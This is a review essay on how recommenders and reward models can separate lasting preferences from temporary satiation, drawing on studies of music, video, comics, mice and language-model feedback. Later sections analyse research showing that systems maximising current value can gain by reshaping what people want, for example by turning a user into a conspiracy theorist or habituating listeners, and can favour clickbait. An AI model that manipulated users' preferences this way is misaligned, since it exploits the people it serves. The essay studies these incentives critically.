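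Zvi and Kaminka tested learned thresholds only in simulation. They took the values of q for 117 users and 42 activities from ElliQ data but drew most of the thresholds at random. With the best version of the algorithm, simulated users accepted about 4.6 suggestions per session after exploration ended, compared with 2.5 with a standard algorithm that had no thresholds. The estimates of q were off by about 0.03 on average.

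Another simulation directly measured the error of a learner that assumes fixed values. It covered one user, all 149 activities and the minimum gaps that ElliQ uses. The algorithm with thresholds misjudged q by 0.025 on average, and the standard one by 0.149. The threshold method therefore recovers base value better if people really switch from certain refusal to a steady chance of acceptance, but if recovery is gradual, there is no sharp threshold to find.

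Exploration took 562 sessions on average. That is more than nine months at two sessions a day, a rate Zvi and Kaminka use in one example, or about seven weeks at twelve a day, the rate implied by the simulation of ElliQ's actual gaps. In a test on one simulated user, starting with a rough idea of each threshold and exploring better-liked activities first cut exploration from 519 sessions to 299.

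### CIRS

CIRS, the system that Gao and colleagues developed to stop recommenders from showing people too much of the same thing, predicts a user's satisfaction with an item as

satisfaction = interest / (1 + e)

Here e is the overexposure term. Interest, which corresponds to base value, is a fixed score for each user and item that a neural network learns from past behaviour. Satisfaction equals interest when e is 0, half of interest when e is 1, and a quarter of interest when e is 3.

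The overexposure term adds up the effects of the items that the user has already received in the current session:

e = α × β × (sum over earlier items of exp(−time × distance / τ))

"Time" is how long ago the earlier item appeared, and "distance" is how different it is from the new one. For videos on the app Kuaishou, distance is the number of category tags, such as food or sports, that one video has and the other lacks. A larger α means the user is more easily bored, a larger β means the item becomes tiresome more easily, and τ sets the time scale.

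Suppose α, β and τ are all 1 and time is in minutes. A video from two minutes ago at a distance of 1 adds exp(−2), or 0.14, to the sum. A video from four minutes ago at the same distance adds only 0.02.

But the formula multiplies time by distance, so if two videos have the same tags, their distance is 0 and the earlier one adds exp(0) = 1 however long ago it appeared. Three food videos at the start of a session reduce satisfaction with the next food video to a quarter of interest, and it stays there even after an hour without food videos. Satisfaction recovers only when a new session begins and the sum restarts from zero. The formula also adds nearly 1 for a video that ended a moment ago, even if it has nothing in common with the new one. Using exp(−time/τ − distance) instead would avoid both problems.

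These problems affect the estimate of interest as well as the predictions. If a user always watches food videos at the same level of overexposure, an interest of 4 with e = 3 fits their behaviour exactly as well as an interest of 1 with e = 0. Variation in overexposure can separate the two explanations only if the formula correctly describes when people recover. Gao and colleagues don't compare their estimates of interest with the responses of rested users.

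#### The Kuaishou study

Gao and colleagues present evidence that overexposure lowers satisfaction, based on activity on Kuaishou from 5 to 11 August 2020. The data cover 7,176 users and 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos, or about 680 views per user per day. They measured satisfaction by the share of each video that the user watched and the time spent in its comments section. Both measures were lower when the user had watched more videos with the same tag in the past hour, and when less time had passed since the last such video.

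Gao and colleagues take this as proof that repetition lowers satisfaction, and point out that even their smallest group contained more than 31,000 views. Large groups make the averages precise, but they don't show what caused the differences. People who skip quickly get through more videos in an hour. Someone who has watched 50 videos with the same tag in the past hour can't have spent more than 72 seconds on each, on average. Fast skipping therefore raises the count of similar videos, shortens the time since the last one, and lowers the share of each video watched, even if nobody is bored.

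The groups probably also contain different people, since heavy users who skim through everything are more likely to reach high counts. A better comparison would use the same person after the same number of videos in a session, with Kuaishou randomly varying how many of those videos were similar. Repetition may well have lowered satisfaction on Kuaishou, as it does in laboratory experiments, but this study can't show by how much.

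#### The simulator results

CIRS trains a recommender by reinforcement learning, using its model of satisfaction in place of real users. For this training, Gao and colleagues multiply the overexposure term by 10 and choose a new time scale. These settings therefore affect how strongly the recommender avoids repetition, as does what the model learned from the logs.

They then tested it on two sets of simulated users, one based on Taobao and the other on Kuaishou. For the Kuaishou simulator, they used a dataset in which nearly every user had watched every video. They treated the share of a video that a user watched as the user's true interest in it, although boredom could have affected how much the user watched. They also added a rule that made users quit when they got too many similar items. In the main Kuaishou test, a user left as soon as two videos in a row shared a tag, but repetition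 had no effect on satisfaction before then.

CIRS collected the most total satisfaction in both simulators. In the Kuaishou simulator, it learned to keep users until the limit of 100 videos. A version without the overexposure term also reached the limit, so the term wasn't needed to avoid triggering the quitting rule, though CIRS collected somewhat more satisfaction in total. The term made a clearer difference in the Taobao simulator, where the version without it became unstable and got worse with further training.

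CIRS also lost its lead as users became more sensitive to repetition. When the Kuaishou rule covered the last four or more videos instead of just the last one, CIRS did no better than some simpler systems. With five videos, it did worse than the standard recommendation model it uses to estimate interest.

These results show that a system that plans ahead can learn to avoid a repetition penalty researchers built into a simulator. They don't show that CIRS recovers base value. Unlike a fixed-value learner, CIRS has a separate term for interest, but the only evidence for its model is that using it led to higher simulated totals.

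### A field test with comics

Research on satiation in bandits relies heavily on simulations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, instead tested with people whether preferences stay fixed, as standard bandit algorithms assume. The team included all four researchers who proposed rebounding bandits.

Participants from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk read 50 comics from five series in under half an hour and rated each one from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of two fixed orders, each with ten comics per series. Forty people read the five series in rotation, and 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups.

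The table shows how much higher the average rating was in rotation than in blocks. "Heavy readers" are people who read comics daily.

| Series | All readers | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

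Across all readers, the differences for the family series and both political series were statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences changed within the session. General tiredness doesn't explain the pattern well. If people had given lower ratings as the session went on, the block order would have helped the series that came first and hurt those that came last, but all five did better in rotation.

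Light readers liked every series more in rotation, as satiation predicts, but heavy readers liked every series more in blocks. For most series, the gap between the two orders grew as light readers read more. To fit heavy readers, the satiation equations would need a negative k, meaning that each comic made the next one from the same series more enjoyable. A service that assumed satiation in everyone would give heavy readers too much variety.

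However, the groups were small, with only 33 heavy readers in total. The researchers calculated the margins of error by resampling individual ratings instead of people. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. One group could also have contained more people who give high ratings, just by chance.

Even if preferences did change, standard bandit algorithms that assume fixed preferences still performed well. Liu and colleagues also assigned participants to several of these algorithms, two of which produced average total ratings of about 324 over the 50 comics, compared with 317 for the fixed rotation and 302 for the blocks. They describe this comparison as exploratory. The experiment had no rest period long enough to measure recovery, so it can't show whether any decline was satiation or wear-out.

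### Keeping interests separate from exposure

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook to store people's interests separately from how much related content they have recently received. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "painting". The system checks that past behaviour supports each one, then shows the user some of them. Users can add or suppress interests, and these edits override anything the system infers later.

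CLEAR keeps a counter for each interest to avoid flooding people with one topic. The counter rises when the user receives matching posts and decays with time. When the count is high, the system promotes the topic less until the count falls. The counter resembles s in the satiation equations. It does not change the stored interest, so if a user has received many painting videos this week, the system promotes them less for a while but keeps "painting" in the user's profile.

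The counter measures how much the system has delivered, not how tired of it the user is, so two users can have the same count even if one is bored and the other wants more. CLEAR's other models still learn from people's responses to topics they have seen too often, so those models could mistake satiation for dislike. Interests that users add themselves persist, but an inferred interest can expire when the behaviour that supports it becomes too old. Someone who takes a long break from running videos because they have had enough of them could lose "running" from their profile.

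Guo and colleagues tested the exposure controls in a six-day randomised experiment. Compared with daily updates, updating the counters in real time and adjusting how strongly they reduce promotion lowered the company's measure of flooding by 15.4%. This is good evidence that the controls limit repetition, but it doesn't show whether people enjoyed their feeds more.

Users report that some of their interests are temporary. When 393 people checked 7,261 interests in their profiles, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. They said that 29% of the interests they rejected, or about 3% of all those they checked, had been transient. They may have grown tired of these interests, or the interests may never have been more than passing curiosity.

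People liked 11.55% of the posts that matched their stated interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they also skipped slightly more of the matching posts within three seconds and spent about 10% less time on each. A reward learner that relied on likes would assign matching posts a higher reward than other posts, while one that relied on skips or viewing time might do the opposite. Satiation is one possible reason for the mixed responses, but the posts may also have been poor examples of their topics, and Guo and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive only.

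CLEAR keeps a record of people's interests, rather than a numerical estimate of base value, and protects that record from some of the effects of recent exposure. When people add interests themselves, CLEAR relies on what they say instead of inferring those interests from their choices.

### Limits of novelty

Recommending new items is one way to avoid boredom, but more novelty isn't always better. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) look for the point at which further novelty stops helping. They ran four standard recommenders on data from MovieLens and Last.fm, grouped the recommendation lists by how varied they were, and checked how often the lists in each group contained the item the user chose next.

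Ayiku and colleagues report that on Last.fm, one common recommender did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. Variety made less difference on MovieLens. The benefit of variety levelled off sooner for users with short histories.

This is weak evidence about boredom or its opposite, because none of the users saw the lists. A list that covers many kinds of film has fewer places for the kind a user is about to choose, so it can match that choice less often even if the user would have enjoyed the list. The method also can't count a film in a list's favor if the user would have liked it but never came across it.

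The heavy comic readers' own ratings of the comics are more direct evidence that variety can reduce enjoyment. In Ratner and colleagues' experiments, people also switched to songs they enjoyed less while their favourites were still the better choice. A service that responds to every skip with something unfamiliar could make both groups worse off. It would also collect little evidence about how people respond to an old favourite after a break from it.

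## Reward models trained on sequences of human choices

Most recommenders that model boredom use a satiation formula their designers wrote in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward models used to train language models learn the reward itself, so the designer has to decide whether that reward may depend on what the person has recently had. Allowing this solves much of the technical problem, but the system still needs a way to choose which value to act on when a person's wants change from day to day.

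### Adding satiation to the state

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning that the reward for an action depends only on the current state. The reward for song A violates this assumption if the state records only which song is on offer, because A can be worth 3 one day and almost nothing the next. If the state also includes satiation s, the reward is b − k × s, so the assumption holds and the standard methods apply.

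With a complete record of exposures, a designer can calculate s for any g. If the listener doesn't plan ahead and the alternative to the song is silence, worth zero, the log-odds that they let the song play are b − k × s. An ordinary logistic regression of plays on s then gives the base value b as its intercept and −k as its slope. The designer can repeat the regression for several values of g and keep the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. This only works if s varies in the record, so the song must sometimes go unplayed for a while.

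A listener who plans ahead is harder to model, because the state must include their satiation with every song they might be saving for later. With ten levels of satiation per song, five songs give 100,000 combinations and twenty songs give 10²⁰. Rawat and Rust call this growth the curse of dimensionality, and describe how researchers approximate solutions instead of computing them exactly, for example with neural networks.

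If some exposures are missing from the record, the learner has to infer s from behaviour. Suppose a service offers a song to a new user, who may have heard it on the radio all week. Before the offer, the learner gives a 60% chance that the user likes the song and is rested (value 3), 20% that they like it but are tired of it (value −1), and 20% that they dislike it (also −1). The user skips it. The chances of tiredness and dislike both rise to 46%, because a skip was equally likely in either case. The service offers the song again after a month, when any satiation has gone. A play then lowers the chance of dislike to 19%, and a second skip raises it to 93%.

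Leaving satiation out of a reward model could do more harm than just making its estimates noisier. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and tested how well a learner could recover their rewards. A learner that treated a biased person as rational but noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias did better than the noisy-rational one, even when it misjudged the bias's strength.

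All but one of the biases that Chan and colleagues tested also made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength, provided the learner modelled the bias correctly. They didn't test satiation, which isn't a mistake, but it can be informative in a similar way. A listener who never tires of their favourite song may play nothing else, so their log won't show which song they like second best. Tiring of the favourite makes them choose another song, which can help show their second favourite.

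### Learning a reward machine from behaviour

A designer who doesn't want to assume the satiation equations can let the learner work out what to remember. One way is to learn a reward machine, a small set of memory states with transitions between them. At each step, the current state and a label for what just happened determine the reward and the next state.

A simple machine for a song has two memory states, rested and tired. In the rested state, a play gives a reward of 3 and leads to the tired state. In the tired state, a play gives 0 and the machine stays tired, while a step without the song returns it to the rested state. The designer can represent wear-out by removing the transition from tired to rested, and dislike by assigning a low reward to every play in both states.

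Earlier methods for learning such machines needed to observe the rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) describes an algorithm that learns the machines from behaviour alone. It needs a record of each action, the situation in which the person took it, and all the labels up to that point. For any candidate machine, the algorithm runs the labels through it to find its memory state at every step, then treats each pair of situation and memory state as a single state. Because the reward depends only on this pair, the algorithm can use the logit rule to calculate how probable the recorded actions would be if the candidate were correct.

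The algorithm searches for a good machine by starting with a random one and repeatedly changing some of its arrows and rewards. It always accepts a change that makes the machine more plausible, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre machine. As the search goes on, the changes become smaller and the algorithm becomes less likely to accept those that make the machine less plausible.

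Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small simulated worlds. In one, an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office, so the office is worth visiting only after a stop at the coffee machine. They trained a new agent on each inferred reward and compared it with the demonstrating agent. The new agent earned the same average reward in one world (1.0) and more in the other two (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37). It could do better because the demonstrating agent made random errors, which the new agent did not copy.

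These results show that a learner can recover a reward that depends on memory without ever observing it. But Topper and colleagues told the algorithm how many memory states to use and which reward values were possible, and a single clear event, such as picking up coffee, changed the memory state. Satiation builds up and fades gradually, so a machine would need many states to approximate it. With two labels and three possible rewards, there are about 530,000 ways to fill in a three-state machine and about 3.5 × 10²⁹ for a ten-state one, while the satiation equations need only three numbers.

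The algorithm's starting assumptions could also favour wear-out over satiation. To encourage simple machines, Topper and colleagues give each arrow a 60% chance of leading back to the state it came from. In a three-state machine, this makes "still tired after a rest" three times as likely at the outset as a move to either of the other states. If a service plays a song constantly, its log contains no rests to correct this assumption.

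### Thirst in mice

Thirst is a convenient test for these methods because an animal that has drunk enough should want water less. Several research groups have analysed the same experiment, in which mice ran freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink from a port at one end point. Another ten were not short of water and had no port.

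*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) presents a method for learning rewards that change over time. The method learns a few maps that each assign a reward to every location in the maze, and it learns a weight for each map at every second of a trip. The reward at a location is the weighted sum of the maps' values there. The method assumes the weights change slowly, as thirst and fatigue would.

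From 160 trips by the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice used as home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, while the weight on the home map rose. Ashwood and colleagues attribute this change to satiation and fatigue. The model predicted the remaining 40 trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward did.

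Satiation is an unlikely explanation because home became more rewarding than water about six seconds into a trip, which is probably too soon for a water-deprived mouse to have drunk enough. Each mouse also made over a hundred trips during the night, and the model's clock restarts with each one, so the water weight is back at its maximum whenever a mouse enters the maze. The model would therefore average out any decline in thirst over the seven hours. The home reward also rose in the mice that had no water port, so the rise doesn't require satiation with water.

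*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. This offers a simpler explanation, because a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. Similarly, the drinker in McAlister's diary bought Pepsi because she couldn't get a Coke.

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse switches between several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on its previous location as well as its current one. Ke and colleagues used stretches of behaviour 500 steps long, compared with roughly 20 for Ashwood and colleagues. They found three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In water mode, reaching the port was highly rewarding wherever the mouse had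 come from. In explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving.

Letting the reward depend on the previous location improved predictions of behaviour that the model had not seen, and including three or four locations improved them further, so history matters in this maze. But Ke and colleagues link the low reward for staying to the 90-second limit. SWIRL also does not count drinks, so it gives a mouse on its first drink the same reward as a mouse on its twentieth if both are in the same place and mode and came from the same direction.

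Another analysis of these mice, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), found two sets of goals and named them "thirsty" and "tired". Mice go straight to the port under the first and return to the entrance under the second. The names are plausible, but the 90-second limit would produce the same sequence. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by removing the limit and recording how much each mouse drank. If mice still left after a few sips and stayed away longer after drinking more, satiation would be the better explanation.

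Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice in an empty arena, using records of behaviours such as grooming and sniffing. A reward that depended on the previous behaviour made predictions worse. They suspect this was because of how they prepared the data. They had merged repeats of the same behaviour into one step and dropped the rarer behaviours, so the time between steps varied widely. Merging repeats is a bad idea when studying satiation, because it removes from the data the repetition that causes satiation.

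### Repetition in feedback on language models

When raters compare answers to train a language model's reward model, they judge each pair separately, so their choices contain no information about how often a user will encounter the preferred answer's style. A rater may enjoy an answer that opens with a joke, but a user who gets a joke every morning may tire of them.

Suppose a joke has a base value of 2 and a plain opening is always worth 1. With g = 0.8 from one conversation to the next and k = 0.5, joking in every conversation eventually lowers the value of the next joke to 0. Rested raters prefer the joke 73% of the time, so a developer using their comparisons trains the assistant to joke every time. After a few weeks of this, a daily user prefers the joke only 27% of the time. A fixed-value learner trained on that user's comparisons treats this as dislike and removes the jokes. A joke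 in every fourth conversation would be worth about 1.65 to this user, more than a plain opening, but neither dataset would lead the learner to that schedule.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people long enough to see such changes. They randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

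In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. Satiation with warmth can therefore explain at most about half of the change. The other half came from people growing to like the colder style, which looks more like familiarity. The warm and cold versions scored about equally on helpfulness, and this hardly changed over the month.

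The warm versions led by an average of 7.4 points over the month. A fixed-value learner trained on all the sessions would estimate a lead close to that average, which is too low for a new user and too high for one who has used the assistant for a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of a warm style in the long run.

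Only ratings after a break could show whether people's declining interest in the warm versions was satiation or wear-out. The trial had a two-day gap every weekend, so comparing each Monday's ratings with the previous Friday's would be a start, though two days may be too short for slow satiation to fade.

Half of the participants talked to a version of the assistant with a memory, which received summaries of earlier conversations covering facts about the user, their preferences and the advice the assistant had given. People noticed the memory, but it had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant. Such summaries don't track exposure, so a summary could include the fact that a user likes jokes but not how many the assistant has told them.

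To include exposure, a developer would have to decide what counts as a repeat. A song is the same recording each time, but an assistant rarely gives the same answer twice, so users are more likely to tire of attributes such as praise, bullet points or a cheerful tone. A developer could keep a stock of past exposure to each attribute, as in McAlister's model of soft drinks, and lower a new answer's score in proportion to the stocks of the attributes it contains. The stocks would miss some exposures, because people may encounter the same style in other assistants.

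### Tired raters

A rater who compares answers all day can tire of the work and start choosing carelessly. If a rater picks at random in 20% of comparisons, an answer they would otherwise choose 95% of the time wins only 86% of the time, and the estimated gap in value shrinks from 3 to 1.8 in log-odds. This kind of carelessness shrinks all the gaps but keeps the answers in the same order.

Raters can also tire of a style, which can reverse their preference. If each comparison is one step and the numbers are the same as before, a rater who sees a joke in every comparison prefers the plain answer from the fifth comparison on. The reward model would then learn to avoid jokes because the rater had read too many, although someone who uses the assistant once a week might enjoy each one. Rested raters cause the opposite error.

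If both answers contain a joke, the rater's fatigue with jokes lowers both values equally and cancels out, because the logit rule depends only on the difference between the values. The fatigue distorts the comparison when only one answer contains a joke. A developer could record how often each rater has recently seen an attribute such as jokes, include that count when fitting the reward model, and replace it with the user's count when scoring answers for that user. This would correct for the rater's satiation without assuming that the user has none.

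A designer who can't observe a rater's condition can treat it as a hidden variable. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) develops this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses these comparisons. It cites neuroscience evidence that partly hidden internal states shape how people respond to stimuli, and it allows these states to depend on more than the previous step. The theory covers a tired rater in principle, but it doesn't show how fast real raters tire or recover.

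### Which value to optimise

A learner that knows exactly how a person's wants change still needs a rule for which of those wants to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question by modeling the person as having a "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how they evaluate what a system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. They point out that adding the cognitive state to the model's description of the world makes the mathematics work but does not settle which reward function to use when evaluating each action.

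Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules. The table shows six of them applied to a service that chooses between songs A and B for each of ten plays, with satiation counted as part of the cognitive state. The listener starts rested and doesn't hear A anywhere else. The last column is the sum of what each play was worth to the listener at the time.

| What the service maximises | What it plays | Total current value |
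|---|---|---|
| Current value, summed over all ten plays | A five times, spaced out | 17 |
| Current value of the next play only | A twice, then B and A in turn | 16 |
| Value as judged by the listener at the start | A ten times | 6 |
| Value as judged by the listener at the end | A seven times, then B three times | 9 |
| Value as judged by the listener if the service had never existed | A ten times | 6 |
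| Current value, without affecting the listener's satiation | B ten times | 10 |

Under the rule that relies on the listener's judgement at the end, the service plays A until the listener is tired of it, then stops playing it just long enough for them to remember it fondly when they judge the whole session. A company could encourage similar behaviour by rewarding its recommender for good results in a monthly survey. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human feedback resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after they have read it.

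Under one of the other two rules, the designer picks a single cognitive state as the correct one. If that is the rested state, the service plays A ten times. The other rule rejects any plan that the person would judge worse than doing nothing in at least one possible state. Suppose a service has only one song, which is worth 3 to a rested listener but falls below zero after several plays. A tired listener would judge every play worse than silence, so the rule forbids playing the song even once.

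Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either reward a system for influencing people in undesirable ways or make it too cautious to be useful. Satiation may be an easier case than theirs. A rested listener who knows that they will tire of A doesn't want to hear it ten times in a row, and a tired listener is usually happy to hear it again next week. Both would agree to the schedule in the first row of the table. Carroll and colleagues note that designers have to decide what belongs to the cognitive state and what belongs to the outside world. If the designer treats satiation as a circumstance, like the weather, instead of as a change in what the person values, there is only one reward function and no conflict to resolve.

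On this view, a service should maximise current value over time, and it needs the base value and the rates of satiation and recovery to predict what current value will be.

A person's earlier plan can conflict with what they want now. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If Alice has eaten lentils four nights in a row, satiation may explain much of her request, and a different healthy meal would serve both her plan and her current wants. If she has changed her mind about her health, no healthy meal will resolve the conflict, and the assistant has to follow either her earlier instructions or her new ones.

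An assistant shouldn't always follow a person's plan or always follow their current wants. Plans rest on forecasts, and many of the students who chose snacks weeks ahead later wanted less variety than they had planned. But someone learning the piano may be sick of scales on a Tuesday and still be glad on Sunday that they practised. An assistant that cancels the lessons because of Tuesday's mood repeats the original error, with larger consequences, by mistaking temporary satiation for a lasting loss of interest.

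### Shaping wants in order to satisfy them

A system can also maximise current value over a long period by changing what people want. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first such item at −100 but, once converted, rates each further item at +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore gains by converting him, although he would have objected beforehand.

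They prove a more general version for a simple class of cases, in which the system can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises current value over a long enough period will always make the switch. Any reward lost in making the switch doesn't matter in the long run, because the system loses it only once.

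Satiation can give a system a reason to change a listener's tastes, because a listener who never needs variety is easier to satisfy. The best schedule of A and B yields about 1.52 per step, since the listener needs breaks from A. Suppose ten plays of bland background music, worth 0.5 each, would teach the listener to enjoy it at a steady 2 without ever tiring of it. The service loses about 10 units over those ten plays and gains 0.48 per step afterwards, so it comes out ahead after about 32 steps in total.

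Such a change can happen without persuasion. In one of Curmei and colleagues' models of changing tastes, each exposure moves the listener's taste vector a fixed fraction of the way towards the item's vector. If the fraction is 5%, the listener's tastes move halfway after 14 exposures. Curmei and colleagues base the model on the mere exposure effect, and cite an experiment in which people's ratings of an unfamiliar product shape rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each showing.

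Making the system plan less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. It protects people from slow manipulation but exposes them to overuse of whatever they like now. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today and lowers trust later. A system that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Satiation creates a similar problem for Das Sarma and colleagues' soda drinker, who thinks only about the next drink and keeps drinking soda long after alternating with water would have been better.

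Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that a few weeks with an AI system can change what people want from it. After a month, participants who had talked to warm versions of the system rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship about 6 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who had talked to cold versions. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later. About 23% of participants became sadder about the end of each week's conversations while liking the assistant less, and this was more common with the warm versions. The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

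The researchers chose how warm each version was, so the trial doesn't show that a system would learn to do this by itself. But a reward learner that measured value by people's intention to come back would have scored the warm versions higher, even as people found them less engaging. Adding a satiation variable would not fix the learner, because the satiation equations assume that a person chooses an option less as they enjoy it less, whereas these people enjoyed it less and wanted more of it.

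### Whether predicting the next choice is enough

A sceptic could argue that a service only needs to predict what people will choose next, not know what they value. A predictor that includes recent exposures can learn that people skip a song after five plays and welcome it after a week, without having to separate base value from current value. It also doesn't require people to be rational, which Rawat and Rust count as an advantage of methods that only summarise or imitate behaviour. In earlier tests, simple models of brand choice predicted purchases better than a satiation model did, even when satiation had produced the purchases.

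This is a good argument for a music service that only has to choose what to play next and whose log already contains rests of many lengths. With songs A and B, looking one step ahead is almost as good for the listener as planning further ahead. The argument is weaker when the service considers a schedule it has never used. If it has always played A daily, its log has no data from which a predictor could learn what happens after a month without A.

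Rawat and Rust use Danish car taxes to illustrate the problem. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rates have varied so little that past data alone can't show what a large cut would do. Researchers estimated what drivers value and used those estimates to simulate other taxes. They found that lower taxes on new cars combined with higher fuel taxes could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. A model of satiation can likewise use responses to shorter rests to predict the response to a month's rest.

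However, that prediction is reliable only if the equation behind it is. If g is estimated only from gaps of a day or two, the model will extend the same rate of recovery to a month. The refugees' ratings of their daily food suggest that recovery may not continue at that rate. A service therefore still needs long gaps in its data, but estimating values gives it a reasoned guess about how long the gap should be.

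Accurate predictions of choices can also lead to bad recommendations, because people sometimes choose things they enjoy less. A recommender that perfectly predicted the choices of Ratner and colleagues' listeners would queue the less-liked songs they switched to, and one that did the same for Kirk and colleagues' participants might offer more of a style they had begun to find dull. A reward learner trained only on choices would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the learner needs evidence other than choices, such as ratings of how much people enjoyed what they chose.

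## Asking people and offering again

A service can ask people why they turned something down, or wait and offer it again. Both methods provide evidence that ordinary choices don't. Asking is quick, but people use the same button to mean different things, and they are bad at predicting their own satiation. Offering again avoids both problems, but some people will get things they don't want.

### Buttons for "tired" and "dislike"

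Pandora has let listeners separate satiation from dislike since at least 2006. Listeners could choose "I'm tired of this song - don't play it for a month", a label quoted in *"I'm tired of this song" button* (Zimmerer, 2006), which asked for the same option on another music player. A community manager on Pandora's forum recommends the option to people who are sick of a track but don't want to give it a thumbs down (thread opened by ymmrek22). The option works on stations but not on playlists. A thumbs down keeps the track off that station for good, according to Pandora's *Set feedback on a source*.

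The rest period may now last longer than a month. In the forum thread *Undoing "I'm tired of this track"*, the listener bp4437 estimates that songs took roughly six months to come back. Pandora's staff reply that listeners can't undo this temporary rejection, although they can change a thumbs down, which is otherwise permanent.

Spotify added a similar control, called Snooze, much later. It was starting to test Snooze with paying subscribers in May 2025, according to Android Authority's *Spotify just dropped meaningful new features for both Premium and free users*. Snooze removes a song from a listener's recommendations for 30 days, which Spotify's *Experience a New Dimension of Music Discovery With More Controls* describes as "leaving the door open for a future reunion". The older Hide button has no time limit, but Spotify's *How to hide and unhide songs* explains that a song hidden in one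 playlist can still play in others.

The two controls are easy to confuse because listeners reach Snooze by first tapping Hide. When circusenvy asked on Spotify's forum where the snooze feature was, a moderator answered that it was called "Hide Song". Another moderator later explained that Snooze was available only in the mobile app. So some listeners who hide a song are probably just tired of it.

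A fixed rest of 30 days suits some songs better than others. If a listener keeps 90% of their satiation from one day to the next, only about 4% remains when the song returns. If they keep 98%, more than half remains, and they may well skip a song they still like. A six-month rest would reduce that to about 3%, but would make the listener who recovers faster wait longer than necessary.

YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains that people who mark a video "Not interested" can then give a reason, either "I've already watched the video" or "I don't like the video". Neither answer fits someone who has seen too many cooking videos this week but would like more next month.

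People can also tell a service which of their choices to ignore. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) admits that the company's systems had treated everything people streamed as representative of their taste, including songs that parents played for their children. Listeners can now exclude such music. But a system that models satiation should still count these plays as exposures, because a parent can tire of a song they played only for their child.

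### How often people use the buttons

Most refusals come without an explanation. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of data from the video app Kuaishou, where people can press "Do not recommend" or "Report". Only about 29% of users pressed either button. Among those who did, 60% flagged fewer than one in a thousand videos they saw, and about 96% fewer than one in a hundred. Both buttons take several taps to reach, so an unflagged video may still have been unwelcome.

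Many people don't know that such buttons exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US, and 44% had never heard of "Not interested". Of those who had, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

The button worked better than that rating suggests, at least on the homepage. The researchers created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average, more than any other method tested. But no method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations shown beside a playing video. The data come from August 2022, and YouTube may have changed since.

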